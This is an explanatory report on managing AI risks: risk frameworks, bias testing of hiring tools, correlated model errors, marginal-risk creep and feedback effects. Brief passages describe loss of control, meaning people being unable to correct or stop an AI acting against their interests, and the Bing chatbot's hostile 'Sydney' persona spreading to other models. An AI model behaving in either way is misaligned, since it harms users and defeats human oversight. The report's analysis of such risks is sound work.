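# Anticipating systemic and long-term risks in AI risk management

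## What is AI risk management, and what makes a risk systemic, cumulative or long-term?

AI risk management means finding out how an artificial intelligence system could cause damage, judging how serious the damage would be, and deciding what to do about it. Companies that develop AI do this work, as do the banks, hospitals and government offices that use it. Much of it concerns specific harms that people can trace to one system and to identifiable victims, as when a hiring tool rejects qualified women or a chatbot reveals a customer's records. Staff find the fault and correct it. Another part of the work concerns harms that nobody can point to yet, because they would arise across many systems, build up slowly or lie years ahead. This part is called anticipation, and it involves identifying, estimating and preparing for a risk before incidents reveal it.

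### The risk management cycle

Organisations usually use the same procedure for both kinds of work, one that risk managers developed for other fields. A widely used version is ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The current edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), offers guidelines for any organisation and any type of risk, but organisations cannot be certified for following them. ISO confirmed the edition in 2023, and one of its committees is now reviewing a draft replacement.

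Suppose a bank wants an AI model to decide on loan applications. It first sets the scope and criteria: which model, customers and laws matter, how much risk the bank will accept, and what counts as a minor or major consequence. Staff then identify risks by asking what could go wrong and why. They might list the chance that the model rejects creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group. Comcover's *Undertaking the Risk Management Process* (2020), a guide from the Australian government's insurance fund, recommends wide consultation at this stage because risks that aren't identified won't be analysed.

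In the analysis, staff estimate how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how well existing safeguards work. Risk managers call the level of risk before any safeguards the inherent risk, and the level that remains afterwards the residual risk. Staff then evaluate the result against the criteria. The NSW Government's *Risk Management Process*, a handbook for agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, lists four possible decisions: treat the risk, accept it, share it (through insurance, for instance) or avoid it by changing or dropping the plan. If the bank treats the risk, it tries to lower the likelihood or the consequence. It might retrain the model on better data, or have a loan officer check every refusal. The bank then monitors the results and repeats the process when the model, the law or the customers change.

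### Risk, harm, hazard and incident

Harm is damage that has occurred to people, property, institutions or the environment. Risk is possible harm, usually described by its probability and severity. ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) keep the steps of ISO 31000 but prefer the definition in a safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, where risk means the probability and severity of harm to people. The choice matters because the objectives in ISO 31000 are the organisation's own, so damage to outsiders counts only if avoiding it is one of those objectives. Comcover even advises that an assessment is pointless unless it helps the entity achieve its outcomes. That advice is sensible for an office planning a small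 purchase, but it leaves out much of the possible harm from a product that might weaken public trust in news.

In the wide sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines the term more narrowly in *Name it to tame it*. There, an "AI incident" must lead to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is an "AI hazard". For example, if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse notices, the event is a hazard. It would be an incident if the patient took the dose and fell ill.

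Disaster researchers use "hazard" to mean the source of a possible harm. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) adopt this meaning in *AI-Related Risk* and divide risk into hazard, exposure (who or what could suffer) and vulnerability (how badly the hazard would affect them). A small hazard can carry a high risk when exposure is large. For example, a model that errs once in a million answers is a serious worry when it answers a billion questions a day, though it would be a minor one in a single office.

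To compare risks, analysts commonly multiply:

risk = probability × severity

Zanotti and colleagues illustrate the idea with volcanoes. In an example with invented figures, one volcano has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an eruption that would cost €5 billion, which gives an expected loss of €500,000 a year. Another has a 1 in 50 chance each year of an eruption that would cost €100 million, an expected loss of €2 million a year, so the smaller eruption ranks higher. But if geologists have underestimated the chance of the larger eruption by a factor of ten, its expected loss is €5 million a year and it ranks above the smaller one.

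Most organisations lack figures of this kind and use a grid instead. Comcover's has five levels of likelihood, from rare to almost certain, and five of consequence, from insignificant to catastrophic. Each combination is rated low, moderate, high or extreme, and managers deal with the highest-rated risks first. Staff place a risk on the grid using available information and past experience. For events that have never happened, Comcover suggests interviews, news articles and current developments. These may be the best evidence available, but they are a weak basis for ranking a familiar data leak against an unprecedented catastrophe.

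### One system or many, sudden or gradual, present or future

People often combine three separate distinctions by treating "systemic and long-term risks" as a single class and contrasting it with the "immediate" harms of today.

Risks differ in scope, speed and timing. A systemic risk arises from, or spreads through, connections among many systems, firms or institutions, whereas a specific harm belongs to one system. A cumulative risk builds up from many small effects, each of which may look acceptable alone, while some other harms happen all at once. A long-term risk is one whose main harm lies years ahead, whether it comes suddenly or gradually. Six examples show that these properties can combine in many ways.

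| Example | One system or many | Sudden or gradual | Present or future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased loan decision | One | Sudden | Present |
| A data leak | One | Sudden | Present |
| An outage at a shared AI provider | Many | Sudden | Present |
| Loss of workers' skills | Many | Gradual | Can start now, main harm later |
| Erosion of trust in information | Many | Gradual | Can start now, main harm later |
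| Loss of control over advanced AI | Either | Either | Main harm in the future |

An outage at a shared AI provider is a clear example of an immediate systemic risk. If hospitals, airlines and payment firms all send their requests to one AI company, they all fail when it does. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written from within the US Federal Reserve system, examines a related danger from AI agents, which take actions as well as producing predictions. It argues that when many agents run on one underlying model and affect one another, the main concern shifts from the single deployment to the whole population of agents. Part of the paper models cascades in which each failure makes further failures more likely. In such models, a cascade dies out if each failure triggers fewer than one other on average, but can keep growing if the average is above one. This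 work is theoretical and does not estimate how often such cascades occur.

A long-term risk can also develop quickly. Loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, may happen gradually as institutions hand over one decision after another, or it may happen within days. Comcover treats time and speed of onset as separate questions. This distinction is useful because an observant organisation can have time to react to a slow risk, while a sudden one may give no warning. A risk that is both distant and sudden is hard to manage because preparations have to be complete before the first clear sign.

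A risk can also change its place in the table. A biased loan model at one bank is a specific harm. If most lenders buy the same model, the applicants it wrongly refuses have few other places to borrow, and the fault becomes systemic even though the software is the same. The rating also depends on who assigns it. Comcover gives the example of a maintenance division that falls behind schedule, which is a missed target for the division but can mean the failure of a key system for the wider organisation and, in extreme cases, danger to life.

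### How the term "systemic risk" travelled from finance to AI

The idea of systemic risk began with banks. In the runs of the 1930s, the failure of local banks set off further failures across the financial system. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace how the concept developed formally in the financial literature of the 1980s and 1990s and entered policy with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, on interbank payments. The Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009) observes that people often used the term without a precise meaning because it came from policy discussions rather than economic theory. It quotes a working definition that the G10 group of wealthy countries proposed in 2001: the risk that an event will cause a loss of value or confidence in a large part of the financial system, serious enough that it would probably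 damage the real economy. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, also complained that nobody had defined the term clearly. Their own much-cited definition contrasts "breakdowns in an entire system" with breakdowns in its individual parts.

Writers on AI apply the same contrast to a different system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says systemic risk arises from the interactions of AI systems with each other and with markets, democratic institutions and social networks, and stresses that it can arise even when every system works exactly as its designers intended. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) cautions against simply applying one field's list of systemic risks to another, because a banking collapse and a pandemic, for example, spread through different structures.

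The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk differently, tying it to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Hacker and colleagues object that this conflicts with decades of research in finance, where interactions between components matter more than the properties of any one of them. They propose four criteria instead: the scale of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and a complexity that lets failures cascade. They also show that a single model can create systemic risk if hiring, lending and content moderation all depend on it. Other sources they describe are several models with the same weakness, a model embedded in a large online platform, and a model on which a police force or public agency relies.

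"Systemic risk" now refers both to harm that spreads through connections and to harm on a very large scale. A risk can easily have one of these features without the other. A provider's outage that lasts an afternoon spreads widely but may do modest damage. A biological attack that one group plans with the help of one model could kill enormous numbers of people without any chain of failures among firms. The first meaning is more useful for managing risk because managers can look for the connections through which harm could spread. Scale is a matter of severity, which the ordinary risk management cycle already covers.

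### An early map of systemic risks

In December 2024, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues published *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, an early systematic attempt to classify these risks. They searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents for closer checking and 86 for the final review. The team drew 13 categories of systemic risk from a rapid reading of those 86. Five concern politics and the state: the erosion of democracy, the concentration of power, failures of governance, threats to security, and warfare. Three concern how people are treated and earn a living: discrimination, violations of fundamental rights, and economic disruption. The other five are environmental damage, harm to animals or to AI capable of suffering, large-scale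 influence on information, irreversible social change, and loss of control over AI.

In addition to the categories, there are 50 sources of risk, meaning causes or contributing conditions. Some are technical, such as the opacity of AI models or the speed at which they operate. Others concern markets and institutions, such as dependence on a few providers, races between developers, and rules that lag behind the technology. A third group concerns knowledge, because subtle or slow harm is hard to recognise and to attribute to anyone.

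Several of the six examples fit the map's categories only loosely. Biased lending fits under discrimination once it happens on a large scale, and loss of trust falls under both information and democracy. The outage has no category of its own but appears among the sources of risk, as dependency on providers and as centralised platforms. The loss of workers' skills has no entry. The closest entries are overreliance on AI in critical sectors and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it.

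The list is broad partly because the search terms included "catastrophic risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact", which describe the scale of a harm. Uuk and colleagues say they follow the AI Act's definition of systemic risk rather than the one used in finance. They also say that they did not judge how plausible any of the risks were, that many of the documents were not peer reviewed, and that fuller coding was still to come. The 13 categories are therefore a record of what scholars had worried about in print by 2024, without rankings or probabilities. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) still reproduce all 13 beside other classifications of AI risk in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*.

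Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks from AI are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than a sudden accident. This may describe the literature correctly, but it would be dangerous as a rule for risk managers, because the paper's own list of sources of risk includes failures that cascade through networks and errors that happen too fast for anyone to correct in time.

In principle, the ISO cycle covers systemic, cumulative and long-term risks. ISO notes that any consequence can escalate through cascading and cumulative effects, and Comcover asks readers to consider emerging and future risks as well as current ones. In practice, the same steps are much harder to apply to some risks than to others. For the biased loan model, the bank can set the scope, count the wrongful refusals, compare them with a limit and withdraw the model. For the erosion of trust in information,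 no single organisation sets the scope or owns the risk, there is no agreed count of the harm, and no one company can remove the cause. Ziosi and colleagues add that standards bodies wrote most AI-specific risk standards for narrow systems, before today's general-purpose models existed.

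## How do risk frameworks detect and correct specific harms such as bias, privacy breaches and security failures?

The ISO 31000 cycle applies to any kind of risk, so organisations that build or use AI often add AI-specific guidance. A leading example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops technical standards. The framework is voluntary and covers every industry. It lists 72 outcomes that an organisation should aim for, grouped under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

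Under "govern", an organisation decides who is responsible. It keeps an inventory of its AI systems, trains the people who oversee them, and makes executives accountable for the decision to use each one. It also plans how to retire a system safely and what to do if a supplier's model fails. Under "map", staff describe one system in its setting: its purpose, its users, the laws that apply and the people it could affect, including those who never use it. They estimate how likely and how large each effect is, drawing on similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. They should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead.

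Under "measure", staff choose tests, starting with the most significant risks, and write down which risks they cannot measure. Thirteen of the outcomes concern evaluating the system itself, including its reliability, safety, security, privacy and bias. NIST wants people who did not build the system to take part. Under "manage", the organisation ranks the risks and chooses a response to each. It needs a way to switch the system off, a way for people to appeal against the system's decisions, and a plan for monitoring the system after release.

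NIST lets organisations choose which of its framework's outcomes to pursue and does not tell them how much risk to accept. A hospital and an advertising agency could both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same error rate.

### Long-term and systemic risks in the NIST framework

NIST's opening summary describes AI risks as "long- or short-term" and "systemic or localized", but none of these words appears in the framework's 72 outcomes. The closest outcomes are to track unanticipated and emergent risks, to consider ways of tracking risks that nobody can yet measure, and to follow a procedure for responding to a previously unknown risk once someone has identified it. A few others are to describe effects on society or assess the environmental impact of training a model.

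These outcomes give staff a reason to look further ahead but no method for building a risk scenario, choosing a time horizon or adding up small effects across many firms. NIST also writes that development should stop when "catastrophic risks are present", but gives no test for deciding when they are. By contrast, staff who check for bias or security flaws can use long-established tests.

### What NIST changed in 2025 and 2026

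In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A notice above NIST's online *Executive Summary* repeats this instruction and confirms that a revision is in progress, but the 2023 text was still current in August 2026. The change would directly affect the "govern" function, because one of its categories covers workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. Misinformation can also build up across many systems, so deleting references to it would remove a prompt to think about cumulative risk.

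NIST has been adding guidance for particular settings. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, it plans a profile, or adapted version, of the framework for operators of critical infrastructure, with a concept note dated April 2026. The consultancy KPMG (2026) describes a draft profile that extends NIST's cybersecurity framework to AI, for use alongside the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework.

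On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In newer US documents, "SI" therefore refers to the same technologies that "AI" did, including quite ordinary ones.

### Management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation as a whole. It describes a management system for AI, meaning a permanent set of policies, roles, objectives and checks. Managers write an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess risks to the organisation and, separately, its AI's effects on individuals and society, then choose controls. Internal auditors check whether colleagues apply the controls, and managers correct any problems the auditors find.

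ISO/IEC 23894 helps with risk assessment. Irigoyen and colleagues explain that it offers techniques for applying the steps of ISO 31000 to AI. It is guidance, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, under which an outside auditor can certify a company.

A certificate is evidence that a company runs the process, but it is weak evidence about any particular product, because the company can document its policies, hold its reviews and still sell a biased model. Buyers also need the test results.

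### A hiring tool from first warning to correction

Suppose a company uses software to choose which job applicants to interview. In this invented example, 600 men and 600 women apply. The software selects 180 of the men (30%) and 126 of the women (21%). Staff divide the lower rate by the higher one:

selection ratio = 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as a benchmark for such ratios. A ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a practice may look neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. Since the software selected 30% of the men, it would have to select at least 24% of the women to meet the benchmark. That is 144 women, 18 more than it selected.

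The company now investigates, first checking whether luck could explain the gap. If men and women had equal chances, a difference this large would arise roughly once in 3,000 such rounds of hiring. With only 100 men and 100 women, the same percentages would still give a ratio of 0.70, but a gap of that size would arise by luck about one time in seven.

Next, staff check whether men and women applied for the same jobs. The totals could look like this even if the software treated the sexes identically:

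| | Men who applied | Men selected | Women who applied | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 400 | 160 (40%) | 220 | 88 (40%) |
| Job B | 200 | 20 (10%) | 380 | 38 (10%) |
| Both jobs | 600 | 180 (30%) | 600 | 126 (21%) |

Here the rates are equal within each job. The overall gap appears because more women applied for the job with fewer places. Changing the software would not address that, though the company might ask why so few women applied for job A.

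In another version of the example, the gap remains within each job. Staff examine what drives the scores and find that the software gives extra points for unbroken employment, which counts against people who took parental leave. They remove that factor, retrain the model and run it again on the old applications. The retrained model selects 174 men (29%) and 156 women (26%), a ratio of 0.90. Before using it, they check that the new scores predict job performance at least as well as the old ones. They also compare smaller groups, such as older women, because good average results can hide bad results for some groups. After release, they recalculate the ratios every quarter and give rejected applicants a way to ask for a human review.

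### What the four-fifths benchmark can prove

A ratio below 0.80 does not prove unlawful discrimination. Under US law, an employer can defend a selection method by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally useful method with less discriminatory effect.

A ratio above 0.80 also doesn't prove that the software is fair. If it selects 30% of 10,000 men and 25% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.83, which meets the benchmark. Yet 500 fewer women than men get an interview, and chance can't plausibly explain that gap with so many applicants. The ratio also depends on whether staff compare selection rates or rejection rates. In the original example, the software rejected 70% of men and 79% of women. Dividing those rates gives 0.89, which sounds far less alarming than the selection ratio of 0.70 for the same decisions.

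The benchmark is best used to prompt an investigation. Official interest in it has weakened in the United States, where President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing rules on adverse impact. Applicants can still bring their own cases under the employment statute.

### Privacy and security tests

Privacy staff follow the same steps with different tests. They list the personal data a system uses and ask whether it needs all of it. They might then try to make the model repeat private records from its training data, or to work out whether a particular person's record was in that data. If an attempt succeeds, they can delete the records and retrain the model, or restrict what it may output, and then repeat the attempt. NIST warns that techniques for protecting privacy can make a model less accurate when data are sparse, which can affect fairness. A company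 that fixes a privacy fault should therefore run its bias tests again.

To test security, a team usually plays the attacker. It may feed the model misleading inputs, corrupt its training data or try to steal the model itself. In a November draft that concentrates on AI agents, NIST (2026) classifies such attacks by when they happen in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The classification helps a team notice which kinds of attack it has never tried. Once the team finds a weakness, engineers fix it and the team attacks again.

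A clean security test result does not stay reliable, because attackers invent new methods. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems for security. Security teams therefore have to keep testing a system for as long as it is in use.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act will make much of this work compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including hiring tools, credit scoring, biometric identification and AI that helps to run critical infrastructure. Irigoyen and colleagues describe the core duty, in Article 9, as a documented risk management system that operates throughout the product's life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify and evaluate the risks of normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.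 It must then reduce them, if possible through better design, and otherwise through safeguards, information and training for users. Before selling the system, the provider must also test it and put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements. For most hiring tools, the provider carries out this check itself.

After the sale, the provider must collect and study data on how the system performs, and the organisation using it must watch for problems and report them to the provider. The provider must notify the authorities of any serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning about it, but within 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify even if nobody suffers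 physical harm.

The EU's 2026 amendments postponed these duties for hiring, credit and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as toys, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Before these dates, a provider can treat the requirements as a target, but other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, already apply.

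Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information for users. This matters for longer-term risks because a vendor can remove a biased factor from its scoring model but can do little about what happens to a labour market in which nearly every employer uses similar software.

### How the US bank regulator applies the loop

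In banking, supervisors are adapting existing rules to newer AI systems. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework to help its examiners judge how banks use AI in areas such as lending, payments and customer service. It mainly covers generative AI and agents, since the OCC has separate principles for older kinds of models.

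Bank examiners are to look at what a system may do, what would happen if it failed, which controls restrain it, who oversees it, how the bank would recover, and what evidence shows that the controls work. The main principle is that controls should be stricter where the possible consequences are worse, with technical sophistication mattering less. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

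Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors that a bank may consider, including whether a decision can be reversed and how sensitive the data are. An employee approves each action in advance for some uses, and for others watches the system and can step in. The suggested monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could do serious damage. The firm stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

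The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A lending error remains a credit or compliance risk, so responsibility for it clearly stays with the managers who already handle those risks. But the OCC also says banks need not add up their AI risk, so a bank could review ten uses of one supplier's model separately without calculating what would happen if all ten failed together. The suggested internal reports may mention such concentrations, but the OCC does not require this. By contrast, NIST's draft guide on technology risk, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), recommends combining information about AI, cybersecurity, privacy and suppliers so that executives can compare risks across the whole organisation.

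Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that the two US bank regulators recently told examiners to focus on material financial risks. Examiners who follow this instruction closely might miss a biased chatbot that does real harm to customers but costs the bank very little.

### Why the loop works, and where it breaks down

The hiring case went well because staff could count the people selected and compare the groups. The company had chosen the software and could change it or stop using it. Each round of applications produced new figures within months, and engineers knew how to remove the factor that caused the gap. Privacy and security teams often have similar advantages. Leaked records can be found, and a tester can repeat a successful attack to see whether the repair holds.

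Even here, people can disagree about what to measure. Suppose 50 of every 100 male applicants and 30 of every 100 female applicants meet a job's requirements, and software selects exactly those people. It makes no mistakes, but its selection ratio is 0.60. To reach 0.80, it would have to select at least 10 women who do not meet the requirements, reject at least 13 men who do, or combine the two. Someone who cares most about accurate decisions will call the original software fair. Others will reply that the requirements may reflect past discrimination, for instance if the company based them on the careers of its mostly male managers. NIST accepts that ideas of fairness vary between cultures and uses, and that measurements can reveal a trade-off without settling it. A company also has an incentive to choose the measure that makes its product look best.

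Tests can also make a system seem safer than it is. If a security team makes 1,000 independent attempts to break a system and every one fails, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million attempts a day, that would mean up to 3,000 successes a day. This calculation assumes that real attackers use the same methods as the team, which they may not. Developers can also train their models on the questions in public tests. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST launched a service in July 2026 that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. Such data make a test harder to game, but NIST cautions in its own framework that laboratory results may differ from those in real use.

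The loop also depends on someone noticing the harm and reporting it. A rejected applicant sees one rejection and cannot compare it with hundreds of others. The employer has the full figures but may not calculate the ratio, and the vendor may never receive those figures. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed problems of this kind at a NIST workshop in May 2026. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) summarises the resulting report on gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to AI incidents. The agency says work remains on collecting better evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

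## Why does checking one system at a time miss systemic and cumulative risks?

The company in the hiring example tested its own software on its own applicants, found a fault and removed it. It had no information about how those applicants fared elsewhere. A check like this can miss harm in at least four ways. Many systems may make the same mistakes. Small increases in risk may add up from one release to the next. People and institutions may react to a system in ways that magnify its effects. The damage may also fall on outsiders whose losses the company does not count. Some researchers argue that slow processes like these could end in catastrophe, even if no single AI system ever fails dramatically.

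### When every employer makes the same mistake

Suppose that every qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and that each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is:

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each using a screening model that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten employers use one model with the same settings, they reject the same people, and 20% of qualified applicants get no interview from any of them.

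Errors can do damage even when they overlap only partly. Suppose the employers use ten different models, but every model misreads a foreign qualification that 5% of applicants hold, and rejects those applicants. Each model also independently rejects about 16% of the other applicants, which keeps each employer's error rate at 20%. About 5% of qualified applicants are then rejected by every employer, roughly half a million times as many as if all the errors were independent.

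| | Each employer's error rate | Average wrongful rejections per applicant | Qualified applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 2 | 1 in 10 million |
| One shared blind spot | 20% | 2 | 1 in 20 |
| One shared model | 20% | 2 | 1 in 5 |

An auditor who checked one employer would find the same error rate in every row, and so would an auditor who averaged the results from all ten. The difference appears only if someone tracks the same applicants across employers.

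In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined whether systems built from shared components tend to fail the same individuals. Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for shared errors among large language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the team looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

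On the second leaderboard each question had three wrong answers, so random mistakes would match a third of the time. The models' mistakes matched 60% of the time on average. On the first leaderboard they matched 42% of the time, against about 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may choose them more often, which would explain part of the agreement. Still, an employer who buys a better model from a different supplier may gain less independence than they expect from the switch.

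The team then had 20 models rate how well 60 real résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none, since every employer would pick the same quarter. Some of these people were poor candidates, so not all of them were wrongly excluded. The newest models tested date from late 2024, and the percentages may differ for current ones, but the link between accuracy and shared errors is a reason to expect more overlap.

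Shared models can hurt some applicants and help others. In a further simulation, each employer had one vacancy and applicants could choose among their offers. When all employers used one model, the applicants whom human raters had scored highest were less likely to find a job than in markets with several models. But the people who did find jobs got ones they liked better, because anyone wanted by one employer usually had other offers too. With one shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled the chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random. A regulator would therefore need to know who loses, as well as how many people find work.

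Shared errors can even distort the tests. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and Kim and colleagues found that such graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. A company could easily test its product with a grader that makes the same mistakes. Leaderboards already contain the data needed to compare models' mistakes, but few researchers have used them for this. New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but little research examines what happens when several employers use the same algorithm.

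### How small increases in risk add up

Developers of advanced AI often measure marginal risk, the risk that a system adds relative to a chosen baseline such as an earlier model. Suppose a developer accepts any release that adds no more than 5% to the risk of the one before. After twenty releases that each use the full allowance, the risk has grown by a factor of:

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

Each of the twenty assessments shows an increase of just 5%. If the developer had compared every release with the original model and allowed a total rise of 50%, the ninth release would have exceeded the limit. All twenty increases could happen within a year if ten companies each released two models and compared each one with the riskiest model already on the market.

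The example assumes that risk rises with each release, but it may not, because developers also improve their safeguards. Percentage increases can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean many more deaths than a 5% rise in shark deaths. It recommends stating increases in absolute terms. Likewise, multiplying a risk by 2.65 matters a great deal if the risk starts at one in a hundred, but hardly at all if it starts at one in a billion.

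Older safety-critical industries often set fixed limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They found that AI developers use a mix of baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises unnoticed while companies gain a false sense of safety.

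In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) focus on the choice between two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it shifts whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. They found that developers' policies do not consistently specify which baseline applies. They want companies to specify it and to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

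Developers still have good reasons to use marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence from which to calculate their absolute probability. Comparisons are easier, because testers can find out whether a new model helps a novice more than a web search does even if they cannot say how likely an attack is. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in ordinary workplaces. An organisation that wants to replace an old process with AI often cannot score either the process or the AI, because the true outcomes arrive late, cost too much to establish or never become known.

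In *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, adds a commercial reason for marginal assessments. A fixed standard could hold back careful companies if their rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. The Forum concedes that marginal assessments can lead to "risk creep", its term for the boiling-frog effect.

A competitor's model is the most doubtful baseline. By October 2025, at least six developers referred to it in their safety policies, according to Williams and colleagues. The usual reasoning is that strict safeguards add little protection if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker ones. For deliberate misuse, this is true only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. For accidents, harm grows with the number of users.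 If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000, a company with ten million users endangers about 100 of them, regardless of what its rivals sell. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, they could all behave recklessly because each expects the others to.

A model's marginal risk also looks smaller when the world is already more dangerous. If nothing else could cause a catastrophe, a model with a 10% chance of causing one adds ten percentage points of risk. If other models already make a catastrophe 80% likely, the same model adds only two points, because it makes a difference only in the remaining 20% of cases. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to this way of thinking with the example of a biology laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. *Intolerable Risk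 Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with standard tools such as web searches, but rejects comparisons with every available model, because models without sufficient safeguards are already widely available.

Marginal risk is the difference one release makes. To judge whether the total risk is acceptable, somebody has to add up the changes across releases from a fixed reference point. This is feasible. The Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed its models' risk before safeguards.

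### Feedback between AI systems, users and institutions

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so Sydney became part of the text that developers use to train new models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reports that other companies' models slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting, and that developers now usually adjust their products to prevent this. The harm was small, but the case suggests how a fault in one product can reach a competitor's through users and press coverage, without any technical connection. Testing the Bing chatbot could reveal the personality, but could not show that it would appear in other companies' models.

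Reactions can also magnify an effect. Suppose chatbots make it easier to apply for jobs, and an employer receives 100 more applications a week. The employer responds with stricter automatic screening. Applicants then get fewer interviews and apply for more jobs, which brings another 50 applications, then another 25, and so on. The total increase approaches 200. In general:

total change = first change ÷ (1 − g)

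Here g is the further change that each unit of change causes, 0.5 in this example. If g is 0.9, the total is 1,000. At 1 or above, the total keeps growing until something else stops it, as in the cascades of failing AI agents described earlier. Reactions can also reduce a change. If employers limited how often people could apply, so that every 100 extra applications led to 50 fewer, g would be −0.5 and the total would settle at about 67. Tests of the chatbot and the screening software cover at most the first step, because g depends on what applicants and employers do next.

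Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, gives a real example from universities. A teachers' strike interrupts a course for a few weeks. In a rigid degree programme, students may need that course before they can take several others, so a short interruption can grow into a delay that leads some of them to drop out. Neither the strike nor the curriculum alone would have caused this. Paz argues that AI can cause harm in the same way, without a defect in any component.

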